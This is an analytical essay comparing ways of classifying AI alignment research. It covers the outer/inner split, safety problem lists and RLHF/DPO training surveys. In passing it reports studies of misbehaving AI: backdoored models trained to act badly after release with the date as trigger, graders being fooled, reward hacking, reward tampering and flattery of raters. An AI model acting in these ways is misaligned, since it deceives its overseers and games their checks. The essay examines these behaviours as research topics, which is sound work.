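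Outer alignment also includes the question of whose values to specify. Shen and colleagues ask good questions about this, such as whether a model should match the values of every culture or only some. They then adopt Anthropic's three goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and say that a thorough discussion of human values is beyond their scope. The chapter is mainly about how to give a model an objective once somebody has chosen it.

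The inner alignment chapter depends heavily on Hubinger's work. Its definitions and types of failure come largely from the 2019 paper, and its one method, relaxed adversarial training, comes from one of his posts. In this method, one system describes situations in which a model might behave unacceptably, without having to construct them in full. A second system judges whether the model would misbehave in those situations, and developers penalize the model if so. The chapter ends with five experiments that Hubinger proposed in another post in 2019. In one, researchers would include an agent's latest reward in what it observes, then change the displayed number to find out whether the agent had learned a goal of its own or was just following that number.

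Another of the five would train an agent where several simple goals explain the rewards equally well, and then separate those goals to see which one it had learned. Langosco and colleagues had already done essentially this with CoinRun. Shen and colleagues do not cite them, though they do mention goal misgeneralization in their overview, citing Shah and colleagues. They probably omit the CoinRun experiment because their chapter defines inner alignment in terms of mesa-optimizers, and the agent in that experiment may not be one.

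Shen and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that many proposals on inner alignment and interpretability were still theoretical or mere thought experiments, but they argue that these areas were indispensable. That is a reasonable defence of the split, because a survey arranged by training method would have had nothing to include on inner alignment, and newcomers might not have noticed the omission.

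Experiments have since filled some of the gap. The later version of the paper by Ngo and colleagues describes an experiment, published in 2024, in which Hubinger and others trained language models to behave well during training and badly after release, with the date as the signal. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived further safety training. The experiment shows that standard methods may fail to remove such behaviour, but not that it would arise on its own, since the researchers planted it. Ngo and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that reverse-engineered transformers, the type of network used in language models, and found a simple internal optimization procedure. This is closer to mesa-optimization in the original sense, though still far from a system with plans of its own.

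### Turner's objection

The most thorough criticism of the split is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Turner reads the split as a plan for building an aligned system, in which developers capture what they want in a loss function (the score that training tries to reduce), train the AI with it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing that same objective. Turner thinks every part of this plan adds a needless difficulty or assumption.

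Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. Following the plan, they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a proposal would produce, and train the AI to seek high grades. If they succeed, the AI cares about grades, and about diamonds only as a way to get them. A sufficiently capable AI would look for proposals that fool the grader. Turner is 95% confident that such proposals exist for any grader of this kind, since the range of possible inputs is enormous and real tasks are hard to define precisely. The developers would have trained an AI that tries to exploit their own grader, and the grader would have to withstand it.

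Researchers have not found an objective that a powerful optimizer could safely maximize, even for modest goals such as making diamonds or copying a strawberry. Turner concludes that grading is the wrong approach, because it fails for simple goals as well as for human values. People usually conclude instead that alignment is hard.

The alternative is to think of a loss function as a chisel, which can shape a statue without resembling it. When developers reward an AI for putting away trash, they strengthen whatever computations led to that action. The reward shapes the AI's motives but need not become what the AI wants. Developers could therefore use an imperfect reward, provided they understood what motives it would produce.

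Turner cites human beings as evidence that this can work. Turner relies on shard theory, an account of human values which holds that people's brains reward them for various things, but people come to care about things like friends or fun, not only about the reward. By the standards of the split between outer and inner alignment, human values would count as a failure of inner alignment, yet they are the only human-compatible values anyone has seen develop in a generally intelligent mind.

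The argument about graders is strong against the plan Turner describes, but the argument from human beings is weaker. It shows that values can form without a perfect objective, whereas developers need to produce particular values on purpose, and people brought up with similar rewards can end up wanting very different things. Even without a grader, developers still face the central problem of predicting what a given kind of training will make an AI want.

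### Failures that fit both halves

Another complaint is that people cannot reliably tell whether a failure is one of outer or inner alignment. Shen and colleagues' own survey is an example. They illustrate inner alignment with a game-playing system that exploits a loophole to satisfy its objective while violating the spirit of the game. That system is pursuing the specified objective, so by their own definitions the fault lies in the specification. They also list this kind of failure, under the name "specification gaming", as a problem of outer alignment.

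An outer failure can also cause an inner one. Ngo and colleagues point out that if people often reward false statements because they hold false beliefs, a model may learn the goal of being as convincing as possible. If this happened to the chatbot that answers questions about medicines, the raters' mistakes would be an outer failure, but the goal the model learned from them might persist after the company corrected the ratings.

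Whether the CoinRun failure is inner or outer depends on what counts as the specification. The reward was correct, so the failure is inner if the specification is the reward alone. But the designers also chose the training levels, and changing 2% of them largely fixed the problem. Anyone who counts the levels as part of the specification could call it an outer failure.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding a few mazes in which the line was in the way, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, which the training had not settled.

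Differing definitions of inner alignment add to the confusion. In 2020, Hubinger defined it as the question of whether training can guarantee that a model will try to accomplish the objective it was trained on, which doesn't require a mesa-optimizer. A later version, which Turner quotes, defines it as the problem of explaining why training would produce a model that optimizes its loss. *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes defining failures by cause, as outer if they come mainly from incorrect rewards during training, and inner if they come mainly from "inductive biases", the tendencies that make a learning system generalize in one way and not another. This works for clear cases, but deciding the main cause of a mixed case takes judgement.

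In an interview that Turner quotes, Paul Christiano doubts that anyone can look at a system and label its parts as outer or inner. Shen and colleagues express similar reservations in their survey. They advise against "a binary and formalistic dichotomy", say that sorting particular failures can be difficult and inconsistent, and add in a footnote that inner alignment has other definitions.

### Replies and replacements

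Part of the dispute disappears once the uses of the terms are separated. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* argues that people mix up two reasonable meanings. The terms can name threats, meaning ways a system could go wrong, or conditions that would be sufficient for one type of safety proposal to work. Turner's essay attacks that type of proposal. Someone could accept all of it and still find the terms useful for describing threats such as a claw that fools its camera or an agent that runs past a coin.

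The same essay suggests handling ambiguous cases by deciding in advance what the reward must cover and what the training process must get right by itself. Its example is an AI that should not kidnap anyone. People feel that they should not have to specify this for a narrow system, but a general system might really kidnap someone, so its designers have to consider it. In CoinRun, researchers who had agreed that the choice of levels was their responsibility would know how to classify the failure. A survey needs labels that are consistent across a literature, but this approach makes them consistent only within a project, because another team could draw the line elsewhere.

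One defence of the plan is that its first step, as Christiano describes it, is to find an objective that captures what people want "well enough to be getting on with". This is less than the perfection Turner attacks, although Christiano adds that the match would ideally be exact. Another defence is that two conditions can be sufficient for safety without being necessary. Turner does not reject every version of the split, and grants that this way of thinking has some uses.

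For reasoning about a trained system, Turner prefers Hubinger's "training stories". A training story describes the model that developers hope to get (the training goal) and explains why training should produce that model rather than another (the training rationale). For the medicine chatbot, the goal might be a model that reports what the evidence supports and admits uncertainty. The rationale would have to explain why people's ratings should produce such a model instead of one that flatters them. Training stories require more detail than the outer/inner split, but they are better suited to analyzing a single project than to organizing a survey. They are also hard for outsiders to follow. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the framework to discuss competitiveness and gives the terms plainer names for readers unfamiliar with them.

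The alignment cycle of Ji and colleagues is a replacement for the split between outer and inner alignment that does suit a survey. It puts designing rewards under learning from feedback, and moving some of the coins in training under remedies for distribution shift. A reader can place both without deciding who or what was at fault. The drawback is that the headings no longer show which objective went wrong, yet Ji and colleagues still have to address that question when they discuss how hard it can be to tell reward hacking from goal misgeneralization.

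Neither replacement has fully replaced the older terms, though some writers now give them a smaller role. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as the two general ways training by reward could produce a misaligned agent. It mentions "outer alignment" failure as another name for misspecification, citing Hubinger and colleagues, and uses CoinRun to show that a correct reward is not enough. It adds that both failures can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from it.

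Even with these more descriptive names, researchers have to decide which failures each one covers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that delivers its rewards, can count as goal misgeneralization. Ngo and colleagues likewise exclude tampering from their definition of a misspecified reward. They explain that otherwise almost every reward function would count as misspecified, because a system could in principle earn a high score by taking control of the scoring.

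## Lists of unsolved problems, where alignment is one part of safety

Ji et al. and Shen et al. start from alignment and divide it into parts. Other writers start from AI safety and list its unsolved problems. Alignment is one item on these lists, or has no heading of its own. Whether a newcomer counts a piece of research as alignment work can therefore depend on which kind of scheme they read first.

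### Five ways a cleaning robot could go wrong

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five problems that they considered ready for experiments. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a machine learning system. They sorted the problems by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

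| What goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| The objective is right but costly to check | Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can't keep asking whether people have lost anything |
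| The objective is right but the learning goes badly | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but the learning goes badly | Distributional shift | Use office methods that are dangerous in a factory |

"Alignment" is not one of the headings, although side effects and reward hacking would both count as failures of outer alignment.

Amodei and colleagues argue for treating side effects as a single problem because many different machines should avoid knocking over furniture, so a general solution might carry over from one task to another. A designer could instead treat a broken vase as a mistake in one robot's objective and add a penalty for breaking vases. One simple general approach penalizes the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the environment, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. But a robot with this penalty would resist every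 change, including changes that people make. It would be better to compare the future that the robot's actions lead to with the future if it did nothing. Even then, doing nothing can cause harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

Amodei and colleagues left out privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, though they supported work on all of them. They also avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought unnecessary and likely to make the discussion speculative.

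Later writers adopted the list. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark and uses its five problems as topics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) is more critical, and compares three of the problems with real cases to look for difficulties that the existing framework doesn't address. This is a useful check because real cases can reveal problems that the inventors of an imaginary robot didn't think of.

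### Alignment beside robustness

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided the safety of machine learning into four areas:

- Robustness: withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks.
- Monitoring: detecting misuse, unusual inputs and hidden functions in a model.
- Alignment: building models that represent human values and pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety: using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and bad decisions by institutions.

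Two of the 2021 paper's four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 list, and the paper describes itself as a revised and expanded collection. Side effects and reward hacking moved to alignment, and distributional shift moved to robustness. Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer had their own headings. Some additions reflected recent events. For example, the language model GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as it grew larger, though nobody had explicitly taught it to, so Hendrycks and colleagues added the problem of finding dangerous capabilities that a model's designers don't know about. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that monitoring and systemic effects make this list broader than the earlier one.

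In their 2021 list, Hendrycks and colleagues treat alignment and robustness as two parts of safety. Ji and colleagues' RICE scheme instead makes robustness one of four parts of alignment. The 2021 list puts honesty under monitoring, because people can supervise a model more easily if its outputs reflect what it has learned, whereas Ji and colleagues put it under interpretability.

The reversal follows from two reasonable definitions of alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues define it in terms of a system's objectives, so a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign has a robustness problem. Ji and colleagues' definition also covers behaviour, so if the car then drives past the sign, that is an alignment failure, because nobody intended it to.

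*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) rearranges the four areas again. It names all four as approaches to a problem that covers safety, security and robustness, but leaves alignment for the next problem on its list.

### Is work on adversarial examples alignment work?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail, such as a malicious program altered to get past a detector. Under RICE, studying these examples is alignment work, but Hendrycks and colleagues would usually call it another kind of safety work. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* also separates adversarial inputs from alignment, putting jailbreaks under "prompt safety" and giving alignment its own heading.

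Alignment overlaps with robustness even in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. The medicine chatbot, for example, has an incentive to exploit errors in its reward model, much as an attacker looks for inputs that fool a detector. In their section on alignment, Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want learned reward functions to withstand adversarial attack. A defence that protects a malware detector would count as robustness work, but it would also contribute to alignment if it protected a reward model.

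A newcomer will learn more by asking which failure a piece of research would prevent than which field it belongs to. The label still matters in practice, because someone who searches only for "alignment" could miss much of the research on attacks, and an applicant to an alignment funding programme should check which definition the funder uses.

### Eighteen challenges and 214 questions

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, define the two terms in their title separately. A model is aligned if it is trying to behave as its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. Alignment therefore does not guarantee safety, and a developer with bad intentions could even use it to make a model more dangerous. The paper names 18 challenges in three groups:

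| Group | Challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | 7 | How reasoning works in language models; what happens when several AI agents interact |
| Development and deployment methods | 6 | Limits of further training; unreliable interpretability tools; jailbreaks |
| Sociotechnical challenges | 5 | Whose values to build in; malicious use; governance |

Anwar and colleagues attach 214 numbered research questions to these challenges, each question meant to be roughly the size of a dissertation topic. Governance has 34 of them, or 16%.

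Many of the headings state what is missing, such as "LLM Governance Is Lacking". This form can be more informative than a chapter on existing methods, because a newcomer can see both what researchers had established and what they had left to find out. For example, Shen and colleagues built their chapter on inner alignment around mesa-optimizers, while Anwar and colleagues ask whether mesa-optimization explains how language models learn new tasks from examples in a prompt. They report evidence that it could. One study proved that a transformer with 2L layers can simulate L steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, on a two-layer network. But they add that it was still unclear whether models trained on ordinary language do anything similar.

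The paper has 42 authors. The title page marks 14 as having made a "major contribution" and 16 as having an "advisory role", and leaves the first author and 11 others unmarked. These labels don't show who wrote which section, so a reader can't tell from them whose judgement lies behind a particular challenge. Anwar and colleagues present their diverse academic authorship as an advantage over the agendas of AI companies, which mostly promote each company's own research directions.

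*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* focuses on imminent and "relatively undisputed" challenges, and states that it omits agent foundations, cooperative AI and provably safe systems. Thirteen of its 18 challenges are fully technical. It also acknowledges that putting sociotechnical problems in a separate group is an oversimplification, since social questions also arise in the technical work.

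Their definition of safety excludes intentional harm, yet one of their 18 challenges is about people who misuse language models. Ji and colleagues had similar trouble placing misuse. Both groups seem to have thought it too important to omit, even though their definitions gave them a reason to.

### Priorities agreed at a conference

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. This arrangement by stage of work is closer to the alignment cycle than to the 2021 list of four problems. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on the priorities. A committee of eight had written a draft based on earlier work by Anwar, Hendrycks, Ji and others, and the participants commented on it over several rounds.

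Alignment is defined in the glossary but is not one of the areas. The writers explain that scientists still know little about what goals current systems have, if any, so in practice most researchers work on "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". They describe robust systems as ones that continue to behave as intended in a broad range of circumstances. Together, these definitions imply that robustness is alignment that holds under difficult conditions, which is close to the view behind RICE. The writers don't claim that their definitions are better than others and say they chose them only to avoid confusion.

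They also admit that their areas overlap, and give the example of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. Its place in the scheme depends on whether a reader counts it as part of the AI system.

The organisers published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) after a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse. This was a subsection under control in 2025, and the writers made it a separate area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Both editions exclude research on AI policy.

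The 2026 edition also contains evidence against treating every problem as a research problem. It describes the science on child safety and abusive images as "comparatively mature" and says the main needs are common standards, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A problem that people largely know how to solve but haven't solved doesn't fit naturally in a list of research priorities.

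### What 53 experts could rank

The Singapore documents name priorities without ranking them. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank research topics. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 (about 10%) rated at least one topic between December 2024 and March 2025. The form listed 105 topics in 20 categories. "Alignment" appears in the names of two categories, one on training methods and one on scalable oversight. Robustness, interpretability, choosing values, fairness and privacy have their own categories.

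Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the topics in them from 1 to 5 on two measures:

- Importance: solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They ranked the 76 topics that had at least three ratings on each measure. The five highest are shown below, along with two on adversarial attacks and the lowest. The number of ratings is in brackets.

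| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
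| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 |
| 65 | Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 9.75 |
| 76 | Analysing how training optimizes a network | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The exact order means little. If one of the three people who gave the top topic a 5 for importance had given it a 4, its score would have fallen to 19.83 and its rank to third. Different people also rated different categories, so the ranking compares topics scored by different respondents. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional. The broad preference for testing and monitoring over theory is more credible than any topic's exact rank, because it appears across several categories.

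The published top 15 was also supposed to include only topics that averaged at least 4 on both measures, but two of the 15 fall short on tractability and two topics that qualify are missing. One of the missing topics is pluralistic value alignment, the attempt to accommodate several value systems at once, which a funder who read only the summary would not see.

The fixed list of topics limited the answers respondents could give. O'Brien and colleagues took many of the topics from Anwar and colleagues, revised the list with about 15 experts, and deliberately left out governance and sociotechnical research. A respondent who thought that liability law would reduce risk more than any technical work could not express this in the ratings. The list also affected who took part. The researchers mainly invited people whose papers they had chosen as examples of the topics, so people working on something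 outside the list were less likely to be invited.

Twenty-nine of the listed topics have no rank because too few people rated them. These include all 20 under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, which are central to reviews of current harms to people. Their absence from the ranking does not show how important experts think they are. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their many respondents from machine learning may have favoured topics popular in that field. The threshold for severe harm may also have contributed, because a loss of privacy can affect millions of people without killing anyone or costing $10 billion.

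The form included a question about missing topics, and respondents suggested 16 more. But they suggested them in comments, so other respondents could not rate them. O'Brien and colleagues want future surveys to let people add topics. A second round in which everyone could rate the additions would show whether the original list had left out anything experts consider urgent.

### Who decides what counts as a problem

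A list of problems is less likely than a survey arranged by method to miss a problem that no existing method addresses. It is also easier to check, because in a few years someone could go through the 214 questions and record which ones researchers had answered, which no longer mattered and which nobody had tried.

Several of the lists, however, share authors and sources. Steinhardt worked on the 2016 and 2021 lists and contributed to the 2025 Singapore document. Stephen Casper was a major contributor to the paper by Anwar and colleagues and a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore document. The overlap could mean only that experienced people get invited to write such documents, and the Singapore drafts did receive comments from companies, governments and universities in many countries. Even so, agreement among these lists is weaker evidence about what matters than agreement among independent lists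 would be.

The criteria for including a problem matter at least as much as who wrote the list. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems ready for experiments, Anwar and colleagues wanted problems "prime for research", and O'Brien and colleagues measured progress over two years. These criteria are sensible for someone choosing a project or a grant, but they favour problems that researchers already know how to approach over slow theoretical research and failures that call for a law or a change in company behaviour.

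Anwar and colleagues omitted agent foundations, but O'Brien and colleagues included one of its central questions, how an agent can reason about a world that includes itself. Eleven people rated this topic, more than rated any of the top five, and it ranked 59th. Its supporters may think the two-year limit is unfair to it, but because the topic was listed, they have a score and a stated criterion to dispute.

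## Surveys that define alignment as a set of training methods

Many surveys of language models have headings that name the methods engineers use to tune a model. Three examples are *On the Essence and Prospect* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026). All three build on a 2022 paper about InstructGPT, a model whose training method OpenAI later used for ChatGPT.

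### How the InstructGPT paper used the word

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of web text, but customers wanted it to follow instructions helpfully and safely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore called the training objective "misaligned" in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

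In this paper, a model is aligned if it acts as its users intend, which in practice meant being helpful, honest and harmless. All three were hard to measure. Contractors judged what users wanted, although they hadn't written most of the prompts. The researchers couldn't tell what the model believed, so they measured truthfulness instead of honesty. They also stopped asking whether answers were potentially harmful, because that required too much guessing about how people would use them, and asked instead about specific features such as violent content.

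The InstructGPT researchers mainly measured contractors' preferences, which can miss problems with truthfulness. Contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model over 100 times its size, but on a test of truthfulness it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly. Later writers often omit this caveat. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, cite the paper when they call RLHF the canonical approach for aligning language models "with human values".

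"Alignment" also came to mean a stage in producing a model. Raschka's online explainer *LLM Training* describes a "canonical" procedure, based on InstructGPT, of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate sample answers) and alignment. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning as the first step in aligning the model, whereas Raschka places it before alignment. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also refers to an "alignment phase".

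### Where preferences enter

The headings in *On the Essence and Prospect* name three places where human preferences can enter:

- Reinforcement learning: preferences enter through a reward model, as in RLHF.
- Supervised fine-tuning: sample answers or comparisons train the language model directly. In one study, researchers aligned a large model with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples.
- Inference time: developers leave the model unchanged, and put values or examples in its prompt or correct its answers afterwards.

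Wang, Bi and colleagues classify training methods under four topics (reward model, feedback, reinforcement learning and optimization), which they divide into 13 choices, such as whether raters compare answers or give each one a thumbs up or down. Raheja and Pochhi classify them by how each method models preferences, what keeps the tuned model close to the original, and whether the training data is fixed in advance.

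The surveys differ on whether supervised fine-tuning is part of alignment. *On the Essence and Prospect* counts it as one of three kinds of alignment, but Wang, Bi and colleagues treat it as a separate step that developers may merge with alignment. The study with 1,000 examples is therefore alignment research under the first scheme and preparation for alignment under the second.

### Direct preference optimization

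The method that best shows how these schemes work is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the last step of RLHF, which looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the model before this step. KL measures how far the tuned model has moved from π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best possible solution is

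π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, while Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

An answer's score therefore depends on how much more likely tuning has made it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons, says that a rater prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Developers can then train the language model directly on the ratings by minimizing

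−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) need neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Suppose DPO's β parameter is 1, and tuning has doubled the probability that the medicine chatbot gives a careful answer and halved the probability of a careless one. Under DPO's preference model, these changes imply that raters prefer the careful answer 80% of the time. If raters always chose it, training would keep pushing the two probabilities apart, which is why DPO can overfit when raters are unanimous.

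The three surveys classify DPO as follows:

| Survey | Place of DPO |
|---|---|
| *On the Essence and Prospect* | Supervised fine-tuning, because developers train the model directly on answers |
| Wang, Bi and colleagues | Implicit reward model; human comparisons of pairs; fixed dataset; separate from supervised fine-tuning |
| Raheja and Pochhi | Bradley–Terry preferences; implicit penalty for moving from the original model; fixed dataset |

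These descriptions are compatible, and the first survey acknowledges that DPO also represents a reward implicitly. But all three descriptions would stay the same if the raters preferred flattery to accuracy. The schemes describe how preferences get into a model, on the assumption that the goal is to satisfy the raters or developers.

### Success as a score

Surveys of this kind usually compare methods by their scores on tests. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when the task was to write film reviews with a given sentiment, DPO received a reward of 0.72 and RLHF with PPO received 0.53. It concludes that such gains make DPO increasingly attractive for large-scale alignment. Wang, Bi and colleagues describe another comparison, in which PPO did better than DPO. Even if the two comparisons agreed, a method's score on film reviews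 would be little evidence of whether a chatbot trained with it gives safe medical advice.

Wang, Bi and colleagues saw part of this problem. They doubted that mathematics questions were a suitable test of alignment, and recommended tests of truthfulness and toxicity. But they proposed a unified leaderboard as the solution.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a later version of the survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), warns that benchmark scores can rise while a model becomes less useful, because a fixed test doesn't adapt to the new ways a more capable model can fail. It adds that ratings combine helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style in a single score, which a model can learn to exploit.

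This version no longer has "alignment" in its title. It has about 35 pages on training with answers that a computer can check, such as a program that can be run against tests, and about 18 on RLHF and DPO methods. It also shows that one formula describes all of these methods and pretraining, since each makes every word (or part of a word) more or less likely by an amount called the gradient coefficient. This coefficient is always 1 in pretraining, while in a simple method that rewards correct answers it is 1 for every word of a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

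This simplification means that the formula cannot distinguish alignment from teaching a model algebra, because the two differ in what the feedback rewards and the formula works for any reward.

### Governance, unintended goals and whose preferences count

None of the three surveys has a heading for governance. *On the Essence and Prospect* comes closest to the subject when it describes a pessimistic scenario from Anthropic, in which safety proves unsolvable and nobody should build or release highly advanced AI. The survey doesn't discuss who could enforce that. The seven future directions that Wang, Bi and colleagues propose all concern training, feedback or testing.

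Goals that differ from the training objective get more attention. *On the Essence and Prospect* defines a system A as aligned with a person H if, for any two actions y1 and y2,

U_H(y1) > U_H(y2) implies U_A(y1) > U_A(y2)

where U_H and U_A measure how much the person and the system value each action. A chatbot that valued approval would fail this definition wherever approval and accuracy came apart. The definition is therefore broader than the survey's headings, which cover ways to change a system but not ways to discover what it values.

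The survey's list of seven challenges partly makes up for this, since it includes interpretability, scalable oversight and specification gaming. But according to the survey, researchers were concentrating on two of the other challenges, making alignment more effective and reducing the data and training it needs. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues also list interpretability as a future direction, but they want to know which parts of a network produce behaviour such as self-checking, and whether knowing this could make training cheaper. They do not mention using interpretability to detect a hidden goal.

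Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Intentions*, as Shen and colleagues did before them, that earlier surveys were too narrow and mostly dealt with particular aspects, such as classifying methods. Their own survey starts from failures, including factual errors, bias and deceptive behaviour, and discusses RLHF as one of the remedies. The scheme therefore includes deception even though no training method is named after it.

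As for whose preferences count, *On the Essence and Prospect* says that most work ignores the question of which goal is most appropriate. It cites the InstructGPT paper as an example, which is a little unfair because that paper has a section on what the model was aligned to.

Wang, Bi and colleagues come closest to identifying who provides the feedback, in a table of 33 methods. They classify the feedback as human for 29 methods and AI for four, but don't say which humans provided it. One of the 29, contrastive preference optimization, trains translation systems. By the survey's own description, the best and worst candidate translations were chosen using scores from other models.

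Raheja and Pochhi treat disagreement between raters as a statistical problem. They report a proof that developers cannot use comparisons of two answers to find out how preferences differ between groups of raters, and would need rankings of at least three answers. They also describe "preference collapse", in which a model trained without a penalty for moving away from the original model always gives the highest-scoring answer and ignores minority preferences.

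The methods in these surveys are only partly neutral. Developers can run DPO on anyone's ratings, but under the formula for π*, an engineer who chooses β also decides how often the minority gets the answer it wants. Suppose 60% of raters want the medicine chatbot to answer briefly, 40% want a full list of risks, and the original model gives each kind of answer equally often. The fitted scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), so the tuned model's odds of answering briefly are 1.5^(1/β) to 1. It answers briefly 60% of the time if β is 1, but 98% of the time if β is 0.1. Real training may not reach this optimum.

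### Why engineers find the headings useful

The best argument for these schemes is their precision. Anyone who reads the equations can see that DPO has no separate reward model, whereas people can disagree about whether the CoinRun agent's failure was outer or inner. The headings also help with practical decisions. RLHF with PPO keeps four models in memory, while methods such as DPO need only one or two. If the chatbot company has only a record of patients' thumbs up and thumbs down, it could use the column for feedback types to find Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which doesn't need comparisons.

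Some of the distinctions also lead to testable predictions. DPO normally learns from a fixed set of answers, so if that set contains no good answer to some type of question, the model has none to learn from. With PPO, the model writes new answers during training and may find a good one. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that methods using fixed data need it to cover everything the model might say, while methods that generate answers need the data to cover only what the best model would say. PPO should therefore have an advantage when the data lacks variety, and the experiments they cite support this.

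Their claim that the whole scheme is predictive is less convincing. They blame "mode collapse", a loss of variety in answers, on too strong a penalty for moving from the original model, but they blame preference collapse on having no penalty. These may be different failures, but an engineer whose model keeps repeating itself would not know whether to raise or lower the penalty's weight, β. The 13 choices also fail to separate some methods, since DPO and three of its variants have identical entries in the table by Wang, Bi and colleagues. An engineer choosing between them has to read the summaries.

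A survey of training methods doesn't have to cover governance, but a problem arises when it defines alignment more broadly than the topics it covers. *Large Language Models* (2024), for example, defines alignment as steering AI systems towards human goals, preferences and principles, and then presents it through RLHF, DPO and similar methods. The new title chosen by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues avoids this problem by using the term "post-training", which refers only to when the work happens.

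## Reviews that start from people and institutions

Surveys of training methods focus on how developers can change the model. Suppose the medicine chatbot gives accurate answers, but patients trust it so much that they stop mentioning side effects to their doctors. Better ratings or a better reward model would not reveal this problem, because it lies in what patients do. Some reviewers therefore start from the people who use AI, study it or live with its effects.

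### Fitting AI to people, and people to AI

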